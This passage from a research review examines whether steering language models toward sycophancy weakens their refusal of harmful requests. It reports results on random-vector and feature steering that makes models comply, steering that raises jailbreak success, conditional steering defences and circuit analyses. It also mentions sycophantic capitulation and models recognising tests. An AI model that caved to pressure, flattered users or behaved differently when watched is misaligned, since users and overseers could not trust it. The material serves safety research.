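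The three groups mean different things by sycophancy. Li and colleagues made their vector from multiple-choice questions about agreeing with the user's opinion. Wang and colleagues used open-ended answers and counted excessive flattery and validation, while Siu and colleagues tested for dishonesty that reinforces the user's beliefs. These behaviours may not all be related to refusal in the same way.

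Researchers could remove several of these differences by using Qwen2.5 7B, which both Li and colleagues and Siu and colleagues tested. They could steer agreement, praise and refusal one at a time, in both directions, and measure all three each time on the same open questions and harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak attack.

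## Loss of refusal under unrelated steering, and attempts to prevent it

If steering a model towards sycophancy makes it answer more harmful requests, the same mechanism may control both sycophancy and refusal. But refusal might also be so easy to disrupt that many unrelated vectors weaken it. If a harmful request only just passes the threshold for refusal, any vector that slightly lowers the refusal component, or disrupts the layers that compute it, will make the model answer. A vector for sycophancy, a vector for the Portuguese language or a random vector could each have this effect.

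### Random and harmless vectors

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added 1,000 random directions, one at a time, to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B. They gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Without steering, the models complied with none. Another model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. People checked 100 answers that it had labelled harmful and agreed on 94.

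The researchers set each vector's length as a fraction of the average activation length at the same layer. At a fraction of 0.75, Llama gave a harmful answer 4.6% of the time, averaged over all vectors and requests, although its score on a general knowledge test fell by less than 1%. Qwen gave a harmful answer 3.8% of the time at a fraction of 0.5. Llama complied with 13% of the requests involving fraud or deception but only 0.1% of those for sexual content.

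In a wider search of settings on a single request, Llama's rate reached 18% when the random vectors were twice as long as the average activation. Falcon's rate peaked at 3% when the vectors were 0.75 times as long as its average activation, and stronger steering made its text incoherent. Steering had the most effect in the early and middle layers and much less in the late ones.

Steering with vectors that have a harmless meaning weakened refusal about as much as steering with random vectors. Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 sparse autoencoder features from Llama, and steering with these also produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time. On the single request, at the same layer and strength, the features raised the rate by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors did. A feature for Portuguese made the model write in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a request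 it had refused. The most disruptive features included those for brand identity and for verbs that express possibility.

Of the 1,000 features, 353 made Llama answer at least five of the 100 requests. Five is close to average, since the mean rate of 4.6% amounts to four or five requests per vector, and 387 of the random directions also reached five. If all the features were equally disruptive, only about 1% would have had no effect on any request, and the worst would have affected about a dozen. Instead, 18% had no effect, and the worst affected 35 requests. So a vector's direction matters, even among vectors unrelated to safety. But no feature worked on most requests, and success on one category of request poorly predicted success on another.

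These results also don't show that refusal is more fragile than other behaviours, because a model that refuses every request can only change by complying. When Ball and colleagues tested jailbreaks that had all succeeded without steering, random vectors made many of them fail. Random steering may therefore change close decisions whether the model was about to refuse or comply.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

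Korznikov and colleagues argue that overlap with the refusal direction does not explain the loss of refusal. The 30 most disruptive features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with that direction, and the most disruptive one had 0.005. A random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with it. At a steering strength of 0.75, a feature with a cosine of 0.027 moves the activation along the refusal direction by 2% of the average activation's length.

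This seems to conflict with the regressions of Li and colleagues, in which overlap with refusal predicted most of the differences between trait vectors. One possible reason is that the trait vectors pointed clearly towards or away from refusal, while random vectors and sparse autoencoder features barely overlap with it. Overlap therefore cannot account for much of the difference among these random vectors and features. In Llama 2 under prefix injection, a cosine of 0.016 would correspond to a change of only about 0.6 percentage points per unit of multiplier.

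Both findings fit if steering has two effects on refusal:

change in attack success = effect of overlap + general disturbance

Large overlaps with the refusal direction produce most of the differences between vectors, but when the overlaps are close to zero, only the disturbance remains. If the disturbance were similar in size for every vector, it would raise all the rates without weakening the correlation. This may be one reason why removing the refusal component from the trait vectors achieved so little.

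Wang and colleagues found that several distinct directions can control safety refusals about equally well, so a feature that is not aligned with the known refusal direction could still affect refusal through another. Korznikov and colleagues also compared only the 30 most disruptive features with the refusal direction. A regression over all 1,000 features would be more comparable to the analysis by Li and colleagues.

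Steering strength probably matters too, since adding a vector half or three-quarters as long as the activation disturbs it a lot. The presence of a jailbreak is a less convincing explanation because, although it makes the effects larger, overlap also predicted most of the variation on plain requests, the setting Korznikov and colleagues used.

Reversing a vector helps to distinguish moving a control from general disturbance. Adding and subtracting the vector should have opposite effects if steering moves a control, but general disturbance should weaken refusal either way. Li and Kasneci report results in both directions for vectors representing corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average change in attack success rate, in percentage points, under refusal suppression and under AutoDAN, an automated search for jailbreak prompts.

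| Model | Attack | m = −1.5 | m = +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Refusal suppression | −17.0 | +27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AutoDAN | −17.1 | +19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Refusal suppression | −8.9 | +33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AutoDAN | −0.7 | +47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal suppression | +13.2 | +36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AutoDAN | +23.6 | +29.9 |

The Qwen results look mostly as if steering moved the model along a direction that controls refusal. In Llama, steering either way weakened refusal, and by nearly the same amount under AutoDAN, as one would expect if steering disrupted the model more generally. However, each figure averages three vectors, and Llama's attack success rate started near zero, so a vector that strengthened refusal could hardly lower the average. A mixture of vectors pointing towards and away from refusal might therefore also raise the average attack success rate for both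 directions of steering.

Disturbance alone would not explain why subtracting the sycophancy vectors of Li and colleagues had roughly the opposite effect to adding them.

### The first words of the answer

*Steering Externalities* studies a scenario in which a developer steers a model to make it more useful and an attacker can only send it prompts. The researchers built one vector for compliance and another for answering in JSON, a format for structured data. The compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so we would expect it to weaken refusal. The JSON vector is a better test of unrelated steering. It is the average difference between activations for the same requests with and without an instruction to use JSON.

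Both vectors had their intended effects. The compliance vector reduced Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the model's share of valid JSON answers from 69% to 81%. But both vectors also raised attack success rates on 400 plain harmful requests, from 2% to 38.5% for Llama 3 8B with the compliance vector and from 0% to 11.5% for Llama 2 7B with the JSON vector.

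Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. An automated attack that combines several persuasive strategies succeeded on 77% of requests against unsteered Llama 2, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The JSON vector also raised the success rates of two other automated attacks by 4 and 6 percentage points, but this is weak evidence because the researchers used only 50 requests, so the increases amount to two and three extra successes.

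The proposed explanation is that the first few tokens largely decide whether a model refuses. A model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. An answer that opens with "Sorry" tends to continue as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure" tends to continue as help. As a simplified formula:

chance of a harmful answer = chance of a non-refusing opening × chance of a harmful continuation after it

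Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request without refusing only 2% of the time, and 90% of those openings lead to a harmful answer. It then gives a harmful answer 1.8% of the time. If steering raises the share of non-refusing openings to 40%, the rate of harmful answers rises to 36%, even though the chance of a harmful continuation after such an opening is still 90%. A steering vector for JSON output could do this merely by making the answer start with a bracket instead of an apology.

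To test the explanation, the researchers took 125 harmful answers written by another model and compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each token. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then quickly became similar, as expected if the explanation is right. But both models were given the same harmful answer, so after a few tokens the unsteered model also had a non-refusing opening to continue from. The comparison shows where steering changes the predictions, but not how much of the extra compliance comes from that change.

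Steering also made the activations for harmful requests look more like those for harmless ones. In a two-dimensional map of a late layer, the JSON vector moved 58.2% of harmful requests across the line that separated the two groups, and the compliance vector moved 60.8%. Such maps distort distances, however, and the shift could also occur because the model is about to answer, even if it still represents the request as harmful.

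A model can evidently also lose its refusal after the first sentence. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama with the brand identity feature, it first refused to write a scam email and then wrote one.

If the first-tokens explanation holds for sycophancy, a sycophancy vector could weaken refusal by making agreeable openings more likely, even if the model has no general eagerness to please. Researchers could test this by adding the vector only after about the first ten tokens. If the explanation is right, the model should still refuse, though the rest of an ordinary answer could still become more sycophantic.

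The conference version of *Steering Externalities* reports that steering vectors for truthfulness and reasoning also reduce safety. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that eagerness to please connects sycophancy and harmful compliance, because a more truthful model should be less inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

### What a sycophancy vector has to beat

An increase in harmful answers under sycophancy steering is evidence that sycophancy and refusal share a control only if it is larger than the increase caused by random vectors of the same length. The comparison has to use the same layer, tokens and requests, with and without a jailbreak.

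The spread among random vectors matters as well as their average. Suppose random vectors produce harmful answers 5% of the time on average, and a sycophancy vector does so 9% of the time. If one random vector in five also reaches 9%, the sycophancy vector's result is unremarkable. The training experiment in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal* used only three random vectors, so a vector with no special effect would still have the largest effect one time in four, compared with one time in a hundred if there were 99 random vectors.

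Comparison with random vectors is also a weak test, because random vectors point in directions that the model may seldom use, whereas a vector built from real examples changes features that later layers respond to. A sycophancy vector should therefore also be compared with vectors for unrelated traits, and should have a larger effect than they do. There is little evidence that it does. Li and colleagues found that vectors for openness and self-awareness also raised attack success, so sycophancy was not unusual among the traits they tested.

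Comparing traits fairly also requires vectors that change their target traits by similar amounts. When Goyal and Daumé III steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, in general the methods that reduced these refusals more also left the models easier to jailbreak. A sycophancy vector might therefore look especially dangerous only because it changes sycophancy more than the other vectors change their target traits.

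The same control is needed in the other direction, because social behaviours shifted no matter which behaviour Siu and colleagues steered. Passing all these tests would still not prove that the same mechanism controls both behaviours, because the examples used to build a vector may differ in both.

### Steering only some inputs

Researchers have also tried to prevent side effects by steering only some inputs. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced conditional steering, which Siu and colleagues later tested, to add a refusal vector without making the model refuse everything. But the paper reports that results are highly sensitive to the settings, including the similarity threshold used to select which prompts to steer. The refusal vector may also fail to produce a refusal even when the condition correctly identifies a harmful prompt.

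*AlphaSteer* (2025) makes the size of the change depend on the input, so that it needs no on-off decision. Instead of adding a fixed vector, the method multiplies the activation by a matrix Δ and adds the result:

h' = h + λΔh

Here λ sets the steering strength. The method learns Δ so that Δh is close to the refusal vector for harmful requests and close to zero for harmless ones. The second condition is called a null-space constraint because a matrix's null space is the set of inputs it maps to zero.

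For example, suppose harmless requests give activations such as (0, 3) and (0, 5), while a harmful request gives (2, 4). Let Δ multiply the first entry by 3 and replace the second with 0. Steering then adds (0, 0) to the harmless activations, leaving them unchanged. It adds (6, 0) to the harmful one, giving (8, 4), which is further towards refusal if the first entry measures refusal. It would add only (0.6, 0) to a disguised harmful request at (0.2, 4), so the method may offer little protection against a jailbreak that makes harmful requests produce activations like those of harmless ones.

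In practice the constraint is approximate. Harmless requests vary in so many ways that they leave few directions completely unused, so the method has to treat directions in which they vary very little as unused too. A harmless request unlike those in the training sample could still be steered by accident.

Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, credit AlphaSteer with making models refuse malicious requests while preserving performance on harmless ones, but they did not compare their method with it. Their method returns to an on-off decision, steering only if the cosine similarity between the prompt's last activation and a refusal vector, computed at each layer and averaged, is above zero.

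Kwon and colleagues also wanted refusals to be more helpful. They computed an "alternative" vector from the difference between refusals that explain the problem and suggest something safer, and refusals that give no reasons. They removed its component along the refusal vector. During an answer, they gradually weaken the refusal vector and strengthen the alternative vector. After 128 tokens, a quarter of the maximum length, the refusal vector is at half its initial strength and the alternative vector is at one and a half times its initial strength. This schedule fits the first-tokens explanation because it pushes hardest towards refusal at the start.

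The table compares ALTSTEER with three other methods. AdaSteer varies the steering strength with the input, and SafeSwitch uses a trained detector that reads the model's internal state. The columns give the share of JailbreakBench requests refused, the share of harmless requests answered in a test of over-refusal, and accuracy on school-level maths problems.

| Model | Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Maths accuracy |
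|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 93.0% | 93.6% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Conditional steering | 100.0% | 87.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdaSteer | 96.0% | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SafeSwitch | 100.0% | 78.8% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ALTSTEER | 92.0% | 93.6% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 95.0% | 96.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Conditional steering | 100.0% | 93.2% | 1.1% |
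| Qwen2.5 7B | AdaSteer | 71.0% | 90.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SafeSwitch | 100.0% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ALTSTEER | 93.0% | 95.2% | 83.2% |

Conditional steering made both models refuse every harmful request but nearly destroyed their ability to do maths. In Llama, the threshold wrongly triggered steering on many maths questions. Kwon and colleagues had chosen it using the original method's search procedure, on data that contained no maths. Different settings might have avoided the failure, but a developer can't test every subject that users might bring up.

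ALTSTEER had almost no effect on maths performance and did not increase refusals. It steers only when it detects signs that the model is already inclined to refuse, so it mostly steers on requests the model would have refused anyway. This condition missed 23.5% of harmful requests in Llama and 19.4% in Qwen.

The method mainly changed what the refusals contained. Across four sets of harmful requests, the share of Llama's answers that offered an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%, but the share of those alternatives that were unsafe also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Together, these figures imply that the share of all answers with an unsafe alternative rose from about 2% to about 13%. This happened even though the alternative vector had no component along the refusal vector, so removing that component did not make the vector safe. Part of the increase may come from longer answers, which have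 more room for harmful details. In Qwen, which already offered alternatives about 90% of the time, the share of answers with an unsafe alternative rose only from about 5.5% to 7.2%.

The evaluations of these three methods did not include sycophancy. Kwon and colleagues, for instance, tested general instruction-following, maths and over-refusal, so they would not have noticed if a steered model had begun to contradict users who were right. An on-off condition prevents such side effects only on prompts where steering is off.

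A developer could also use a condition the other way round, adding a vector for warmth or agreement only when the model shows no sign of refusing. The vector would then not affect refusal on any request that the condition caught. With ALTSTEER's condition, though, nearly a quarter of harmful requests to Llama would still receive the vector. Disguised requests would be the most likely to receive it, because many jailbreaks suppress the signal that the condition measures.

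Changing the vector itself could help with the requests that a condition misses. *Steering Externalities* describes a preliminary attempt to do this by including harmful prompts among the examples used to build the compliance vector. This reduced the loss of safety while keeping the benefit on harmless requests. Li and Kasneci's learned correction develops this approach further, but they examined sycophancy only in a supplementary test.

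## Whether steering reveals how the model itself produces a behaviour

Steering experiments show how a model behaves when researchers change its activations. They do not show whether the model normally produces the behaviour through the same changes. Suppose a model agrees with the user whenever the sum of two internal quantities exceeds 5:

agreement score = x + y

In ordinary conversations, x ranges from 0 to 8, depending on how strongly the user insists, and y is always 0. Adding 6 to y makes the model agree with everyone, even though y plays no part in its ordinary sycophancy. If this steering also weakened refusal, the side effect would be evidence about y but not about x.

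To find out which quantity the model uses to produce a behaviour, researchers have to remove or replace the activity along a direction while the model is producing the behaviour on its own, and measure how much of the behaviour disappears.

### Tracing both behaviours through one model

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran tests of this kind on refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5 7B. They treated the model as a network of connections, each passing the output of one part to a later part. A circuit is a set of these connections that accounts for a particular effect.

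For each behaviour, they chose a direction at one layer and looked for two circuits. The reconstruction circuit lies before that layer and builds up the activation's component along the direction. The transmission circuit lies after it and carries the effect of steering to the words of the answer.

To test a transmission circuit, they ran the model with and without steering and then combined the two runs. Connections in the circuit kept their values from the steered run, and all others kept their values from the unsteered run. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the steering effect that survives:

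faithfulness = (combined result − unsteered result) ÷ (steered result − unsteered result)

If steering lowers a score from 80 to 40 and the circuit alone lowers it to 44, the faithfulness is (44 − 80)/(40 − 80) = 90%. The researchers required at least 85%.

The table shows what happened when they steered against each behaviour. GPT-4.1 mini scored sycophancy from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Refusal of harmful requests | Sycophancy score |
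|---|---|---|
| No steering | 98.4% | 80.2 |
| Full steering | 3.1% | 38.7 |
| Steering only through the circuit | 9.4% | 39.4 |
| Steering only through random connections | 98.4% | 79.7 |
| Steering with the circuit blocked | 98.4% | 80.0 |
| Steering with random connections blocked | 7.8% | 37.0 |

Each circuit contains only about 4% of the candidate connections, yet it carries nearly all of the effect, and blocking it cancels the steering. These results identify the connections that steering works through, but the model could produce the behaviour through different ones without steering.

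For refusal, the researchers therefore added a restoration test. They picked the 3,000 earlier connections that contributed most to the refusal component and replaced their values with those from a run without the refusal direction. On 64 harmful requests, the average log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt fell from 4.943, equivalent to a probability of about 99%, to −9.734, which is almost zero. They then restored one number at each token of the prompt, the component along the refusal direction at layer 15. The log-odds rose to 4.099, or about 98%, so this one component recovered

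(4.099 + 9.734) ÷ (4.943 + 9.734) = 94.2%

of the loss. Disrupting random sets of connections had hardly any effect in the first place.

This is good evidence that the selected connections affect refusal almost entirely through one direction. But the researchers chose those connections for their contribution to that direction, which makes this result more likely. The disrupted values also came from a run in which they had removed the direction, rather than from a run on harmless requests. The test therefore doesn't show how a harmful request normally produces the refusal component.

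The log-odds also cover only the end of the prompt. When the model wrote full answers with the connections disrupted, it still refused 20.3% of the requests, compared with 93.8% normally. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu therefore do not claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

### Replacing parts of the sycophantic state

The test for sycophancy used a more natural comparison, in which the model received the same question with an instruction either to be sycophantic or not to be. For each of 64 questions, the researchers measured how strongly the model preferred a stored sycophantic answer to a stored normal one, as a difference in average log-probability. The preference was 0.251 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 under the other, so changing the instruction had a total effect of 0.397.

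The researchers then ran the model with the sycophantic instruction, but at the answer tokens they replaced part of its layer 20 activations with values from the other run.

| Part replaced | Share of the instruction's effect removed |
|---|---|
| Component along the sycophancy direction | 29.73% |
| Everything except that component | 48.51% |
| The whole activation | 80.80% |

The first two shares add up to 78.24%, close to the third, but they need not match it, because later layers can combine the parts of an activation in different ways. If either of two signals is enough to make a model sycophantic, switching off one removes none of the behaviour, while switching off both removes all of it. If both signals are required, switching off either one removes all of the behaviour, and the separate shares add up to 200%.

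Even replacing the whole activation did not fully remove the effect. The researchers changed only the answer tokens, so later layers could probably still access the sycophantic instruction in the prompt.

An activation in this model has 3,584 dimensions, so 29.73% is a lot for a single direction, but most of the effect did not pass through it. Steering along this direction could therefore leave refusal unchanged even if the rest of what makes the model sycophantic affects refusal, or weaken refusal even if the rest does not.

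The tests behind the 29.73% for sycophancy and the 94.2% for refusal differ too much to show that refusal depends on one direction and sycophancy does not. The refusal test restored a component after an artificial disruption, while the sycophancy test swapped components between two natural runs. A matching test for refusal would swap the refusal component between harmful and harmless requests.

Other results from the same model also suggest that sycophancy is spread widely. The researchers looked for a circuit that carries the instruction's effect from the prompt to the answer. Disabling one set of 9,776 connections lowered the sycophancy score from about 82 to 20, but keeping only those connections gave a score of just 27, so they were necessary but not sufficient. A circuit of 99,979 connections preserved most of the behaviour, with a score of 75.

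Steering at two stages also worked better than steering at one. A vector applied while the model read the prompt closed 54.5% of the gap between the two instructions, and another applied while it wrote the answer closed 21.0%. Together they closed 74.9%, almost the sum of the two. The vectors differed in layer and direction as well as timing, so this doesn't prove that there are two separate mechanisms. But a test of whether sycophancy steering affects refusal could miss a side effect if it used only one of the vectors.

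All of this concerns sycophancy that the model was instructed to show. A model that defers to users without such an instruction may work differently.

### Overlap between circuits

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did not report how many connections the refusal and sycophancy circuits share, although this would bear directly on whether the behaviours have a shared control. The comparison should be possible. Their reconstruction circuit for refusal has 699 connections, and the one for the sycophancy direction in the prompt has 16,451, both from the same 260,956 candidates. If the circuits were unrelated, the expected number of shared connections would be

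699 × 16,451 ÷ 260,956 ≈ 44

A much higher number would suggest that the two behaviours share a mechanism. But some connections may matter for almost any behaviour, so researchers would also need to compare both circuits with one for an unrelated trait.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared three vectors for refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, one obtained from a difference in means and two by training. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. Yet a larger circuit for one vector contained roughly 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit for another. Each vector also kept most of its effect when it could act only through another vector's circuit, whereas random circuits twice as large preserved less than 10% of the effect.

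Two vectors can therefore point in quite different directions and still act through the same later parts of the model. But the three vectors of Cheng and colleagues all targeted refusal and were added at the same layer, so we would expect their circuits to be similar. A more direct test would add a sycophancy vector and let it act only through the refusal circuit. If the model still became more sycophantic, the two behaviours would share that circuit, at least under steering.

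Cheng and colleagues also found that steering may work differently from ordinary refusal. An attention head's scores set how much it draws from each earlier token, and its values determine what information it passes on. When the researchers held the scores at their unsteered levels, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average across three models. Doing the same with the values removed 64% of the effect. Steering therefore works mainly by changing the information that heads pass on, and hardly depends on changing which tokens they draw it from.

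To recognise a harmful request, a model has to connect words in different parts of it, which presumably depends on which tokens its attention heads attend to. Steering adds its vector at every token, so it may bypass this step. If so, steering would reveal little about how a model fails to recognise a disguised request.

### A direction that failed on new questions

Researchers can also mistake noise for a direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports a search for a direction that distinguishes giving in to a user from holding firm. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B answered trivia questions and then received an objection. When the first answer was correct, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%.

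Qwen gave in more often to simple doubt, which changed 49.7% of its correct answers, than to a complaint that the answer was upsetting, which changed 37.7%. Llama gave in more often to the complaint (52.4%) than to doubt (37.8%). A link between refusal and giving in could therefore appear in only one model merely because the test used the kind of pressure that works better on that model.

The researchers read the activation at the last token before the second answer. They subtracted the mean activation when the model held firm from the mean when it gave in, comparing only cases with the same question. In a pilot with 52 cases from 13 questions in Qwen, the resulting direction scored 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But each activation had 1,536 entries, about 30 times the number of cases. With that many more entries than cases, a difference in means can separate almost any two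 groups it was computed from, even if the labels are random.

To guard against this, the researchers tested each question with a direction computed from the other questions. They also repeated the analysis 20 times with shuffled labels to see how well a meaningless direction would score. As a positive control, they used the same procedure to find a direction for whether the prompt contained an objection at all. They decided in advance that a usable direction had to score at least 0.70 on new questions and beat the shuffled labels by a set margin. These are the results for the full sample:

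| Test | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in, same questions | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Giving in, new questions | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Score needed to beat shuffled labels | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Presence of an objection, new questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Llama's direction would have passed the 0.70 requirement if the researchers had tested it on the questions they used to compute it. On new questions, it did no better than shuffled labels, and Qwen's direction did only slightly better.

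The positive control was much easier than the main task because prompts with an objection are longer and differ in format. The control shows that the procedure can find an obvious difference, but not that it would find a subtle one. The models are also very small, and the researchers examined only one token position. There might be a clearer direction in larger models or in the attention heads, where Genadi and colleagues steered sycophancy more successfully.

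In earlier work, a direction's ability to separate its own training examples is weak evidence. Steering on new questions is a better test, because a vector that fits only noise should not consistently shift behaviour on questions that were not used to compute it. Larger samples also help, and Panickssery and colleagues used 1,000 pairs for their sycophancy vector, compared with the pilot's 52 cases. Studies that read activations from the answer itself have an easier task, because the model may already have written that the user is right.

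The null result does not show that steering would fail. The researchers had planned to intervene only if the direction passed their test, so they never tried steering with it. In the example at the start of this section, y is always 0, so it cannot predict when the model will agree, yet adding to y controls agreement. Similarly, a vector could make these models give in less often even if the activations before the answer barely predict when they give in.

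A program that checked only whether the correct answer appeared in the text underestimated how often the models gave in, by about 18 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Llama, because the models often named the correct answer while abandoning it.

### Vectors that work only on average

A steering vector can control a behaviour on average and still fail on many individual prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested the method of Panickssery and colleagues on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. For about a third of the questions (3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour), steering towards a behaviour made the model less likely to choose the matching answer.

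Averages can hide side effects. If a sycophancy vector strengthens refusal on half of harmful requests and weakens it equally on the other half, the average change is zero, but the model may now answer some requests it used to refuse. Researchers who claim selective control should therefore count increases and decreases in refusal separately.

Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions. Suppose two pairs give the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their average is (4, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with each. If the differences are instead (1, 4) and (1, −4), the average is (1, 0). This average points in the same direction as before, but its cosine similarity with each difference is only 0.24, so it describes neither pair well. Steering was also more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour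 were clearly separated along the steering vector.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes the failures to behaviours that a single straight direction approximates poorly. Sycophancy in Qwen2.5 7B may be one such behaviour, because much of the instruction's effect lay outside the chosen direction. If so, a weak side effect on refusal could mean only that the vector captures sycophancy badly.

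The wording of the examples also affects the vector's direction. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions with seven prompt formats. The vectors worked about equally well, but the cosine similarity between pairs ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.07 could overlap with the refusal direction by very different amounts, so for the same behaviour in the same model, one research group might find a large overlap with refusal and another none.

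These experiments used one model from 2023 and only multiple-choice questions. However, Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, compared several models and found that how well steering works depends mostly on the dataset, not the model. They also found that, for several behaviours, vectors stop working well after reasonable changes to the prompt. A vector that leaves refusal intact in one test may therefore affect it under a different system prompt.

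### Evidence from leading laboratories' models

Most of the evidence on steering comes from open models that are far less capable than the leading ones, because outside researchers need access to a model's activations. Laboratories sometimes use open models too. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a method for extracting sycophancy vectors, and its models included Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, according to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*.

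No leading laboratory appears to have published an experiment that steers sycophancy in one of its own models and measures refusal or jailbreak success, or the reverse. The closest experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, is in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026). For each emotion, they had the model write stories about characters who feel it, averaged the model's activations over those stories and subtracted the average across all emotions.

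Adding the vectors for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, Claude normally disagrees politely with a user who believes that their paintings predict the future. With the "loving" vector added, Claude called this ability "a profound gift". Subtracting the vector made Claude reject the belief more bluntly. The steering was fairly gentle, since the vector in this example was a tenth as long as the average activation. Korznikov and colleagues weakened refusal in open models with random vectors half or three-quarters as long as the average activation.

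There is also some evidence that the unsteered model uses the "loving" direction. Activity along it rose during the most sycophantic parts of Claude's ordinary answers. But this activity could accompany the supportive wording without causing it, and Sofroniew and colleagues did not do a replacement test like the one run on Qwen.

The "angry" vector was also active when Claude refused harmful requests during training. The steering results on sycophancy cover agreement and harshness, not refusal, so they cannot show whether warmth makes Claude both more sycophantic and less likely to refuse. If it does, that would be a form of shared control.

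In another of their experiments, which is slightly more relevant, Claude chose between pairs of activities, some of them harmful, such as helping someone defraud elderly people. Adding a "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity. However, the reported effect is an average over harmless and harmful activities, and stating a preference is different from carrying out a harmful request.

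In the system cards that accompany its new models, Anthropic compares some of these behaviours across models. It found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic and more resistant to misuse than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more vulnerable when someone supplied the opening of its answer or gave it harmful system instructions. Sycophancy therefore fell while some weaknesses grew. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models and was less honest under pressure, so two related problems grew together. But successive models differ in much of their training, so neither comparison can isolate the effect of changing one behaviour.

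Steering a leading model is feasible for its developer. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi recounts that Anthropic announced plans to steer Claude Fable 5 to limit its help with developing frontier AI models, without telling users. After strong criticism, the company switched within 48 hours to visibly handing such requests to an older model.

Leading models can recognise when someone is testing them, and this may change how they behave. Anthropic has suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested and run evaluations of deception and sycophancy under that steering. If a sycophancy vector also altered these representations, both sycophancy and refusal scores could shift because the model no longer treated the conversation as a test. A cross-effect test on a leading model would need to control for this, and one way is to measure the representations with and without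 the sycophancy vector.
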